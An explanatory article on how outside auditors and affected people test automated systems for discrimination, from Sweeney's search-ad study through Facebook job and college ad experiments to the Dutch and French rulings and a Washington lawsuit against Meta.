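# How affected people audit automated decision systems from the outside

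## What an outside audit is and what it can measure

An outside audit is a test of an automated system by people who do not run it and have no access to its code or internal data. At most they have black-box access, meaning they can give the system inputs and see its outputs. Automated systems now set prices and pay, screen job applicants, rank posts and choose advertisements, and the people affected usually see only their own result. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that users of personalised services cannot know what anyone else is seeing. An audit gets around this by collecting many results and comparing them.

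In a well-known early example, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney started from a search for her own name, which brought up an ad hinting that she had an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, and its database held no arrest record for her. Searches for three women called Jill brought up neutrally worded ads from the same company, although it held arrest records under all three names.

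To find out whether this was a pattern, she listed 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on which names Black and white parents give their babies. She then collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. Where she could find a photograph, she checked whether the person's race matched the one associated with the name. Black people appeared in 88% of the pictures for Black-identifying names, and white people appeared in 96% of those for white-identifying names. In September and October 2012, she searched each full name once on google.com and once on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's cache and cookies before each search and kept copies of the ads.

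The inputs here are the names, the outputs are the ads, and the comparison groups are the Black-identifying and white-identifying names. On the Reuters site, 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate ads for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest" (60%), against 308 of 638 for white-identifying names (48%). Dividing 60 by 48 gives the widely repeated finding that a Black-identifying name was 25% more likely to get such an ad. On google.com, 92% of the company's ads for Black-identifying names hinted at arrest or a criminal record, against 80% for white-identifying names.

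### From housing tests to computer systems

Part of Sweeney's name list came from an experiment on human employers. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had answered about 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with closely matched résumés, changing the names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

*AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Head and Metaxa, traces that method to activists who visited housing providers in the 1940s to see whether they treated people of colour equally. After Britain and the United States passed anti-discrimination laws in the 1960s, teams of white English, Black English and immigrant applicants asked for the same housing or job and compared what happened. People who apply for a service to find out whether it discriminates are called testers. In the 1970s, economists at the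 US housing department developed testing into a formal research method.

Two people who test in person differ in more than their race, and a tester who expects discrimination may behave in a way that provokes it. Written applications avoid most of these problems because the researcher can keep the rest of the document the same and assign the name at random.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed carrying the method over to internet platforms, and saw that the target would change. The early housing audits estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much. Google's share of searches, on the other hand, reached 98% in some countries, so an audit of search engines there is an audit of Google. That makes the work adversarial in a way the older studies mostly were not. (In her acknowledgements Sweeney thanks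 Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".)

### Five designs

Sandvig and colleagues also set out five ways to run such an audit, which differ mainly in how much of the test the outsider controls.

| Design | What the auditor does | What the auditor controls | What makes cause hard to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program or its ranking rules | Which parts to examine | Behaviour depends on data that the code does not contain |
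| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects their saved pages | Only whom to ask | Users differ in many ways at once, and they misremember |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated queries and records the answers | Wording, timing and number of queries | Usually no random assignment |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs accounts made for the test | Each account's profile and behaviour, including which account gets which trait | Invented accounts may not resemble real users, and may disturb the system |
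| Crowdsourced audit | Has many real people carry out set tasks and save the results | The tasks, and partly the mix of people | Participants can differ in more than the trait under study |

Sweeney's study is closest to a scraping audit. She chose every query and cleared the cookies to try to keep the searcher's history from affecting the results.

The code audit, one of the five kinds, has a precedent in airline booking. In the 1970s and 1980s American Airlines ran SABRE, the computer system through which many US travel agents booked flights, and it ranked the company's own flights ahead of better ones. Travel agents and competitors noticed, and in 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria and weights to anyone who asked. But Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would tell auditors much about modern platforms, since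 no program contains an explicit instruction to discriminate. Later research mostly supports their doubt. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found only one that had inspected source code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the code that the social network X has published for its feed and found 13 places where the running system relies on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release.

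Sandvig's group thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because a script posing as a user looked risky under US computer-crime law, while a paid person making the same searches probably did not. They had in mind workers hired through an online marketplace, but the label also fits audits that pool observations or records from many real users, paid or not. This wider sense is more useful for questions about pay or prices.

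The categories have since blurred. Auditors now often use browser automation even when they are not imitating anyone in particular, so readers can infer little about an audit's design from its use of fake accounts. Urman and colleagues therefore sort audits by whether the auditor models a particular kind of user. This seems a better distinction, because a platform that personalises its results may show very different ones to a visitor with no history than to a regular visitor.

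### Who does the auditing

Sweeney designed and ran her test herself, though she credits Adam Tanner with first suspecting the pattern. Other researchers work with the people the system affects. For example, researchers and a drivers' organisation together designed *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay. Some audits have no researcher in charge.

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) studies this last kind. Its main case began when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the site's automatic cropping showed only him. Other users posted test pictures and counter-evidence, and built on one another's results. Twitter said it had tested the cropping tool for bias before using it. The paper describes four phases such an audit can go through: someone notices a problem, others become aware of it, people form and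 test hypotheses, and the company fixes something. Many of these audits stop before the last phase.

In an everyday audit, users decide what to test, whereas in a conventional crowdsourced audit the researcher splits the work into tasks and participants may not know its overall purpose. Shen and colleagues argue that everyday audits let users find harms that experts overlook, because some failures appear only in ordinary use or are recognised only by people with the relevant background. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

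Users can also organise when money is at stake. On the website BiddingForTravel, customers of the travel site Priceline reported what they had bid for hotel rooms and whether they had succeeded. Sandvig and colleagues recount that, by comparing these reports, customers came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was false.

The weakness of such efforts is sampling. People post the crops that shocked them and seldom the ones that looked fine, so even a thousand alarming screenshots don't show how often the problem occurs. They can suggest a hypothesis and show that something can happen, but estimating a rate requires a rule, fixed in advance, about which cases to test and record. Users may not need experts to do this for them. According to *MonitrLLM* (2026), research from 2022 found that community members without technical training could lead large audits when they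 had tools to help them form hypotheses and gather evidence.

### The difference between two rates

The basic measurement in most of this work is simple. Let $p_1$ be the share of tests in one group that end in some outcome, and $p_2$ the share in the other. The result is $p_1 - p_2$. Because a finite number of tests leaves room for luck, the auditor also reports a confidence interval, a range of differences compatible with the data. For independent tests and reasonably large groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the usual 95% interval is

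$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If an auditor repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true difference.

In an invented example, an auditor sends 400 enquiries to a letting website that decides automatically who gets to view a flat. Half carry names from group A and half from group B, and nothing else differs. Group A gets 60 viewings out of 200 ($p_1 = 0.30$) and group B gets 44 out of 200 ($p_2 = 0.22$), a difference of 8 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.044, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +16.6 points. The interval includes zero, so a website that treats both groups alike could plausibly have produced these results. With four times as many enquiries and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 4 to 12 points and exclude zero, which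 is why auditors try to work out the number of tests before they begin.

The same formula applied to Sweeney's Reuters counts gives a difference of 11.4 points, with an interval from about 5.5 to 17. That interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent tests and ads for people with the same first name tended to resemble each other. "Arrest" wording appeared in 38 of 47 ads for Dustin, a white-identifying name, but in 6 of 26 for Jill. Treating each first name as a cluster, using the counts in her per-name table, widens the interval to roughly 1 to 22 points, which still excludes zero, but only narrowly.

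A rate also depends on its denominator. Sweeney's percentages count only searches in which an Instant Checkmate ad appeared. On google.com, these ads appeared far more often for Black-identifying names, so the gap widens from 12 points to 36 when counted per name searched: 335 ads suggesting arrest for 835 Black-identifying names (40 per hundred), against 53 for 1,349 white-identifying names (4 per hundred). Both gaps are correct, but the first describes the wording of an ad once it appears, while the second is closer to what someone worried about their own name would want to know.

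### Four claims of rising strength

An audit can support four claims, each needing more evidence than the one before: outputs differ, they differ by group, the system causes the difference, and the difference is unlawful. In public debate, people often treat evidence for one claim as proof of the next.

Outputs nearly always differ, so a difference alone proves little. Sweeney's list happened to include 62 full names twice, and on Reuters, 37 of them got different ads the second time. Two screenshots showing different treatment of two people may therefore reflect only the system's ordinary variation. A careful auditor measures that variation by repeating identical inputs.

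A difference in rates and its interval address the claim about groups. Even a solid result holds only for one platform, in one place and period. Urman and colleagues note that the same ranking algorithm can behave differently in another country because it has different content to rank, and they found the research heavily skewed towards the United States, Western Europe and English-language material.

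Cause is harder to establish. One question is whether the trait under study made the difference or something that goes along with it did. Random assignment answers this, for example when a coin flip decides which name goes on a résumé. Sweeney used the names of real people, and her two groups differed in other ways. On a website that scores how prominent people are online, those with white-identifying names averaged 6.5 and those with Black-identifying names averaged 4.4. She found ads across most of the range of scores, which makes prominence a less likely explanation for her results but doesn't rule it out.

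The other question is which part of the system is responsible. Instant Checkmate might have written more "arrest" ads for Black-identifying names. Or it might have supplied the same texts for everyone, and Google's software, which learned to favour whichever text drew more clicks, might have reflected the prejudices of the people clicking. The company told Sweeney that it assigned texts by groups of last names and not by first names. Privacy International's *Embedded racism determines online advertising placement* records that both firms denied racial profiling. Sweeney acknowledged that her data cannot show which explanation is right. More generally, Bekavac and Mayer say that tests of outputs can show that a system behaves in a certain way, but not why. People sometimes make too much of this limit. An audit can be strong evidence of a pattern without showing its cause, and someone who loses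 a job offer over such an ad is harmed whichever company's software chose the words.

Data alone can't establish whether a difference is unlawful. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer rejects applicants because they are women. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one protected group more than others without adequate justification. The nearest European concept to disparate impact is indirect discrimination.

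As a rule of thumb for disparate impact in employment, US agencies divide one group's rate by the other's and treat a result below 80% as a warning sign. Sweeney applied this test to the neutral ads on Reuters, 40% against 52%, and got 77%, which is below the threshold. Dividing the rates of "arrest" ads instead would have given 81%, just above it. The difference in rates is 11 points either way, which is one reason to report it alongside any ratio. Her choice of neutral ads was the natural one, since the employment test looks at favourable outcomes such as hiring. By her reading, though, the people named in the ads could rely on US employment law only if they had an arrest record and could prove that an employer had used the ad, or information bought through it, against them.

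## Job ads on Facebook and the Dutch and French discrimination rulings

Sweeney could only look at ads that someone else had bought, so she could not tell whether the advertiser or Google's software had produced the pattern she found. An auditor who buys the ads knows what the advertiser asked for. Two US research teams published tests of Facebook that used this method in 2019 and 2021, and campaigners ran a simpler version in Europe. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France both found that the way Facebook distributes job ads indirectly discriminates by gender.

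### How Facebook decides who sees an ad

Before an ad runs on Facebook, the advertiser writes the text, picks an image, sets a budget, chooses an objective, such as views or clicks, and defines the audience (the users who are eligible to see the ad). The platform then chooses which of those users see it. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, call this second phase ad delivery, as distinct from the advertiser's targeting.

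Whenever a user's feed has room for an ad, Facebook runs an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. Facebook usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, within the advertiser's budget. The ad with the highest "total value" wins. Facebook has said that this value combines the bid, how often people are likely to act on the ad, and how interesting or useful the user is likely to find it. An ad that the software rates as relevant can therefore beat one with a higher bid.

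This can turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees the ad. Suppose, to simplify, that an ad's value is the bid per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. A garage bids €1 per click on an ad for a mechanic, and the software predicts that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. The ad is then worth 1.2 cents when shown to a man and 0.8 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 1 cent, the garage wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. In real auctions, rival bids vary and the predictions draw on much more than gender, but the same mechanism applies.

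While an ad runs, Facebook tells the advertiser how many people have seen it, broken down by age, gender and location. It gives no breakdown by race, so auditors have to infer race from location. Advertisers use this report to judge whether their money is well spent, but anyone who can pay for an ad can also use it to measure how Facebook's system delivers ads.

### What a paired-ad test holds constant

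An ad that mostly men see proves little by itself, because more men may have been online that day or other advertisers may have been paying more to reach women. A paired-ad test controls for both by running two ads at the same time, with the same audience settings and budget, and comparing who sees each. Both factors affect the two ads equally, so a difference between the audiences must come from the ads themselves and from how the platform handles them.

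The budgets have to match because a difference in budget alone can change the audience. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with daily limits from $1 to $50, men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women are more expensive to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose more of the auctions to show them ads.

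With those factors fixed, they advertised eleven kinds of job. Each ad linked to real listings, and each job had five versions with different photographs so that the result wouldn't depend on a single picture. All the ads targeted the same audience and ran over the same 24 hours. At the extremes, the people who were shown the ads were 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

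Several further tests, using ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics, made it unlikely that the skew came only from early clicks, with the software showing an ad to more men once men had clicked on it. The skew was there from the start of each run. When the researchers swapped the two ads' images after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

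They also took pictures stereotypically of interest to men or women and made them 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. Facebook showed the "masculine" and "feminine" squares to significantly different audiences, much like those for the visible versions. Since nobody could respond to a picture they couldn't see, Facebook's software must have been classifying the images automatically and using the results to choose who saw the ads. Facebook had recently responded to a lawsuit from the US housing department by saying the department had no evidence that ad delivery played a role in discrimination, a claim that this study made much harder to defend.

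### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook still had a reasonable defence for job ads. US employment law allows preferences based on the qualifications a job really requires. If more men than women are qualified for lumber work, software that looks for qualified people will show the ad to more men. The 2019 design cannot distinguish a difference caused by qualifications from one caused by stereotyping.

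In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) answered this objection by pairing ads for two openings that required similar qualifications, at companies or in industries whose existing workforces differed in gender makeup.

| Job | Workforce with fewer women | Workforce with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, pizza (2% of drivers) | Instacart, groceries (over 50%) |
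| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith, cars (18% across car dealerships) | Reeds, jewellery (62% across jewellery shops) |

Both ads in a pair should reach the same share of women if the software selects people only by their qualifications, and different shares if its selection also reflects who already does these jobs. The workforce figures are rough (the one for Domino's comes from a British pay-gap report, while the ads ran in North Carolina), but the test only requires a clear difference between the two employers' workforces.

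The team ran each pair of ads three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with a budget of $50 per ad. LinkedIn does not report viewers' gender, so the team built audiences from North Carolina's voter records, taking only men from half of the counties and only women from the other half. A viewer's county then indicated their gender. The ads for the whole study cost nearly $5,000.

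On Facebook, the two audiences differed significantly in all nine trials. The Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant difference, and the ninth was just over the threshold. One such result is unremarkable, because nine independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time ($1 - 0.95^9$).

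The LinkedIn result does not prove that its delivery is neutral. In one of the audiences, women made up 54% of the people who saw the Instacart ad and 49% of those who saw the Domino's ad. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to +12 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate skew. But in the same audience, the jewellery ad reached a smaller share of women than the car ad, against the stereotype, and the engineering ads hardly differed. The LinkedIn results therefore showed no consistent pattern, whereas the Facebook results did.

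Facebook might also have blamed the skew on the advertiser's choice of objective. The first ads used an objective that tells Facebook to find people likely to act on the ad, for example by applying, and men and women may differ in how often they do. So Imana and colleagues repeated the tests with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three trials for each pair still showed a significant skew. Some of the skew seems to come from the advertiser's choice of objective and the rest from the platform's own choices.

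Piotr Sapiezynski, who co-led the 2019 study but was not involved in this one, told MIT Technology Review that the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries is negligible (*Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*, 2021). He accepted that someone could argue that selling cars and selling jewellery take different qualifications, so the driver ads are the best evidence against the qualifications defence.

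The ad tests leave open whether men and women differ in how much they want to work for Domino's or Instacart, and Facebook's response relied more on interest than on qualifications. In DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads*, the company said it uses many signals to show people the ads they will be most interested in. Korolova, an author of both studies, objected that Facebook was making this decision for users, who had expressed no preference. Korolova and Facebook disagree about what a platform may do with a prediction, and more ad tests would not resolve that. If women on average click less on ads for mechanic jobs, showing them fewer is efficient for the employer and for Facebook, but a woman who would have applied may never learn of the job.

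### Global Witness's tests in Europe

Evidence from Europe was growing at the same time. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an ad for truck drivers that Facebook showed to 4,864 men and 386 women, making the audience 93% male. In 2021 the campaign organisation Global Witness advertised real jobs in the United Kingdom and found that 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. Global Witness asked Facebook to explain these results and, when it got no explanation, complained to the British equality and data protection regulators.

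Global Witness then extended the test to France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), each ad had an objective under which Facebook looks for the users most likely to click through to the website. The French and Dutch ads could be shown to any adult who lived in the country or had recently been there. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023), the organisation ran nine ads with gender-neutral wording in the Netherlands between 22 March and 23 April 2023, each linked to a real vacancy on the job site Indeed.

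In the Dutch results, women made up 97% of the people who saw the ad for a receptionist. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* reports that men made up 96% of those who saw the ad for a mechanic and 79% of those who saw the ad for a chef. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw the ad for a preschool teacher, 25% for a pilot and 6% for a mechanic. Men made up 12% of those who saw the French ad for a psychologist.

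News reports more often quote two other figures from a Global Witness press release, reprinted by the website Ekklesia: men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic ads, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads. These figures pool all six countries, but the national figures are the relevant ones for a complaint under Dutch or French law. Pooling also hides some variation between countries. The French figure for preschool teachers, for example, was well above the average. Some stereotypes didn't hold in every country. Women made up 45% of the audience for a pilot's job in South Africa and 39% of the audience for a psychologist's job in India.

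This was a weaker experiment than the American studies. Global Witness compared ads for different occupations, so it did not control for qualifications, and it spread the ads over several weeks, so the people online and the competing ads could have changed between them. But with the same audience settings, women were 97% of the viewers of one Dutch ad and about 4% of the viewers of another, and it's hard to believe that changes in Facebook's users or competing ads that spring explain much of that gap. Differences in qualifications are a more plausible explanation for mechanics than for receptionists, because most trained mechanics are men.

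Meta replied that it restricts how employers can target job ads and doesn't let them choose an audience by gender. That is true, but Global Witness hadn't targeted its ads by gender, so the skew must have arisen after it set them up.

### Who has to prove what

In June 2023 Global Witness took these results to two public bodies that examine discrimination complaints. It went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, and to France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights) with the Fondation des Femmes. Both bodies work within European equality law, which divides the burden of proof in an unusual way.

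Normally the person bringing a claim has to prove all of it. Under the European rule, the complainant first has to establish facts from which a court or equality body may presume that discrimination took place (a "presumption of discrimination"). The other side must then prove that there was no discrimination or, if it was indirect, that it was adequately justified. If neither side can then show what really happened, the complainant wins.

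The rule developed partly in response to opaque systems. In 1989 the European Court of Justice considered a pay scheme at the Danish company Danfoss that was too unclear for women to work out why they earned less than men on average. The court held that if a woman showed such a difference across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the scheme did not discriminate. EU legislation later turned this approach into a general rule for sex discrimination cases.

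Outsiders face the same difficulty with an ad delivery system. They can show that 96% of the people who saw an ad were men, but they can seldom show why. If they had to prove the cause, they would usually lose, and the company would benefit from keeping the system secret. The European rule puts the burden of supplying the missing information on the company, the only party able to do so. A rough test still isn't conclusive, because the company can rebut it. Meta was free to respond with its own evidence, such as delivery figures for job ads across the Netherlands or an experiment showing what happens to the audiences when the software can't use gender.

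### The Dutch opinion

The Institute published its decision, opinion 2025-17, on 18 February 2025. It was directed at Meta Platforms Ireland, the subsidiary that manages Facebook's ads in Europe.

The first issue was whether equality law applied to Meta, since it was not the employer for any of these vacancies. Imana and colleagues had noted that it was unclear whether the corresponding American employment law covers ad platforms. The Institute avoided that difficulty by looking at what Meta provides to its users. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, it held that offering job ads on Facebook is a "service" under Dutch equal treatment legislation, which prohibits gender discrimination in providing services. Meta can therefore be responsible for a skewed audience even when the employer has done nothing wrong.

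The Institute then accepted that Global Witness's research established a presumption of indirect discrimination. The practice appears neutral, since Facebook shows every ad to the people it expects to respond. But MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from what users click on and, without monitoring, can build a biased picture of them and reinforce stereotypes.

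Meta did not rebut the presumption. According to the decision, quoted by the CNN reporter Carlotta Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Meta Ireland had acknowledged that gender can be one of the data points in the algorithm and had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping. Test ads could not have established that the algorithm can use gender, because they reveal only who saw the ads. Meta disclosed this because it had to answer the complaint.

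The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor and investigate how far its advertising algorithm stereotypes people, and to take measures to neutralise the effect. Meta had not shown that it did so. This is probably the most consequential part of the opinion, because a company cannot defend itself by saying it never measured how its job ads are distributed by gender. If it does measure this, it will have records that a court could ask to see.

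The opinion is not legally binding. If the dispute goes to court, judges have to take the Institute's findings into account, but they can reach a different conclusion. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who specialises in AI and digital rights, told CNN that the opinion could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or to orders to change particular algorithms. Meta declined to comment.

### The French decision and Meta's response

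The Défenseur des droits reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to the translation in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, it found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this is indirect discrimination. The quoted wording is slightly odd for that finding, because it is close to the usual definition of direct discrimination, which European law allows companies far less room to justify. The indirect label fits the evidence better, since the tests show a difference in outcomes but not how much of it comes from the gender field itself and how much from behaviour that goes along with gender.

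The French body also can't compel Meta to do anything. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make sure job ads are distributed without discrimination. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the body gave them three months to say what measures they had taken. On 4 November 2025, well before that deadline, Meta publicly rejected the decision and said it was assessing its options, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

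Meta has shown that it can change how it delivers ads. In the United States, a settlement with the Justice Department required it to build a court-supervised system that reduces disparities in who sees housing ads, and it planned to extend that system to job and credit ads there. When the Dutch opinion came out, Meta had not made the same changes in Europe, which Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness called "outrageous".

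## College ads on Facebook and the Washington, D.C. lawsuit

Meta's changes to ad delivery in the United States covered housing, jobs and credit, but not education. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), who also ran the delivery-driver ads, tested college ads in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. They found that the audience Meta chose for for-profit college ads had a larger share of Black people than the audience it chose for ads for comparable public colleges. A civil rights group in Washington, D.C. then based a lawsuit on their results.

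On average, students at for-profit colleges borrow more and earn less afterwards than students elsewhere. Black students make up 25% of enrolment at these colleges, compared with 14% at public colleges, and the industry has a history of aiming its marketing at racial minorities. An ad delivery system that learns from past behaviour could continue this pattern, even for a college that wants a racially balanced audience.

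### Advertising real colleges in pairs

The team looked for four-year colleges that a typical user might see as interchangeable. Each had at least 5,000 students, offered online part-time degrees, accepted roughly half or more of its applicants, and already advertised on Meta. The team then formed three pairs of colleges whose student bodies differed sharply by race. For example, they paired Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State, a public university where 7% are.

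To infer viewers' race, the team adapted the location method from its job-ad study, using media markets (each a city and its surrounding counties). The team used North Carolina's voter file, which records race, to select 15,000 Black voters from one group of markets and 15,000 white voters from another, so a viewer's market indicated their race. It discarded views from outside these markets.

This design could mistake an effect of location for an effect of race, so the researchers ran every test again with the two groups of markets swapped. In an extra set of tests that used Florida and North Carolina instead of media markets, about 52% of the people who saw a for-profit college's ad were Black in one arrangement, and about 70% were in the swapped one. The gap between that ad and the ad for the paired public college changed much less, from 12 to 17 percentage points.

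Each paired-ad test ran for 24 hours, with a budget of $50 per ad. The first set of ads showed only a campus or a logo, and their headlines differed only in the college's name.

### The size of the gap

Let $s_f$ be the Black share of the people who saw the for-profit college's ad, $s_p$ the Black share for the public college's ad, and $n_f$ and $n_p$ the numbers of people who saw each. With $s$ as the Black share of both audiences combined, the test statistic is

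$$Z = \frac{s_f - s_p}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_f}+\frac{1}{n_p}\right)}}$$

The team had predicted the direction of the gap, so they counted a result as significant if $Z$ was above 1.64. In the second Strayer trial, the audience was about 54% Black for Strayer's ad and about 47% Black for Colorado State's, a gap of 7.5 points before rounding. The ads reached 1,824 and 1,931 people, which makes the denominator about 0.016 and $Z$ about 4.6.

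The table gives the gap in percentage points for each pair, first for the original audience and then for the swapped one. An asterisk marks the one result that was not significant.

| For-profit college | Public college | Neutral ads | Colleges' own ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer | Colorado State | 6 and 7 | 10 and 11 |
| American InterContinental | Fort Hays State | 3 and 2* | 12 and 13 |
| Monroe | Arizona State | 4 and 5 | 9 and 12 |

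Because the team ran six tests, it also applied Holm's correction, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the others. The same five neutral results stayed significant.

For the last column, the team used the colleges' real ads. Among ads with faces, most from the for-profit colleges showed Black people and most from the public colleges showed white people, so the team picked one typical ad for each. The gaps grew in every case. These results are closer to what users see, but they combine the effect of the college's choice of photograph with Meta's response to it. The neutral ads are therefore better evidence of Meta's role, and they show a smaller effect.

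A third set of ads, which also used the colleges' own pictures, promoted three for-profit colleges that authorities had sued or fined over deceptive marketing. DeVry's ad had a gap of 8 points in both trials, and Grand Canyon's had 5. Keiser's gaps of 1 and 2 points were not significant.

The colleges in a pair still differ in reputation and in who already knows someone who went there. As with the job ads, the test also can't rule out that Meta's software correctly predicted a difference in interest. Imana and colleagues reply that a disparate impact claim depends on the outcome, which Meta would then have to justify. They are right about disparate impact, but a claim that Meta deliberately uses race would need more evidence.

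### When the auditor has to guess race

Only a few US states publish voter lists that include race. Elsewhere, auditors often infer race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial group. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) examines how inferring race this way affects a paired-ad test.

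They applied the method to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, assigning a voter a race when the method estimated its probability at above 50%. Of the people labelled Black, about 50% were Black and 47% were white. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black.

Suppose an auditor uses these labels to build an audience of 30,000, half labelled Black and half labelled white. A neutral ad reaches 6.5% of everyone. Meta's system shows a second ad to 13% fewer Black people than that and 13% more of everyone else. With correct labels, the second ad's audience would be 43.5% Black and the neutral ad's 50%, a gap of 6.5 points. With the inferred labels, the auditor sees this instead:

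| | Labelled Black | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|
| People in the audience | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Of whom Black | about 7,470 | about 2,160 |
| Saw the neutral ad | 975 | 975 |
| Saw the skewed ad | 976 | 1,065 |

People labelled Black now make up 47.8% of the skewed ad's viewers, so the measured gap is 2.2 points. $Z$ falls from about 4.1 to 1.4, and the auditor wrongly reports no significant skew. The gap shrinks because the auditor is comparing a group that is 50% Black with one that is 14% Black, instead of comparing Black people with white people. The groups' shares of Black people differ by 36 points instead of 100, so the measured gap is about a third of what it should be.

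Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, errors in inferring race always shrink a real gap and never create a false one. A significant gap found with inferred race is therefore still good evidence of a real gap, while a null result is much weaker evidence that there is none. The main assumption is that the platform's skew follows people's real race and is unrelated to the labelling errors. If the platform's software reacts to neighbourhood, which the labels also depend on, the errors could overstate the gap instead. Earlier research on Uber users found that inferred race could either understate or overstate a disparity.

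Their correction works backwards from the counts. Call the basic delivery rate $R$ and the skew $S$, so that the ad reaches a share $R \times S$ of Black people and $R \times (2-S)$ of everyone else. The error rates and the two counts for the skewed ad then give two equations:

$$15{,}000\,R\,[0.498\,S + 0.502\,(2-S)] = 976$$

$$15{,}000\,R\,[0.144\,S + 0.856\,(2-S)] = 1{,}065$$

The solution is $R \approx 0.065$ and $S \approx 0.87$, which recovers the true gap of 6.5 points. The auditor uses these values to estimate how many people of each race saw the ads, and runs the significance test on the estimates. In simulations, the corrected test detected skews that the uncorrected one missed. With an audience of 10,000, for example, the uncorrected test missed true gaps of 4 to 13 points.

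The correction is useful for estimating the size of a gap, but the significance test on the corrected counts would raise too many false alarms. The correction magnifies the noise along with the gap, yet the test treats the corrected counts as if the team had observed them directly. In this example, a count of 976 can easily vary by 30 or so through chance alone, which would move the corrected gap from about 4 points to about 9. The paper's simulations don't reveal this problem because they use expected values, and the paper leaves the variance to future work. For now, a larger audience or a stricter labelling threshold seems safer, although a stricter threshold excludes people whose names are weak indicators of their race.

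None of this affects the college study, which used the race recorded in the voter file. But the study included no one in Washington, and a local follow-up might well have to infer race.

### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The Equal Rights Center is a Washington organisation that has long used testers, for instance to document taxi drivers driving past Black customers. It sued Meta in the D.C. Superior Court, the local trial court, on 11 February 2025. The Center's *Complaint* (2025) relies on the study by Imana and colleagues for evidence about college ads, with earlier audits of job and housing ads as background.

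The first of the lawsuit's two claims is based on two local laws. The D.C. Human Rights Act bars businesses that serve the public from denying anyone "full and equal enjoyment" of their services because of race. It covers free services and businesses with no physical premises, and the Center argues that personalised ads are part of the service Meta provides in return for users' data. The Center alleges disparate treatment, on the grounds that Meta steers ads partly by race or by proxies for it, and also disparate impact. It argues that violating the Human Rights Act in dealings with consumers also violates the D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act.

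The second claim, brought under the consumer law alone, is that Meta deceives its users. Meta tells users that it picks the ads most relevant and valuable to them. The Center says this is misleading if race is part of how Meta picks the ads.

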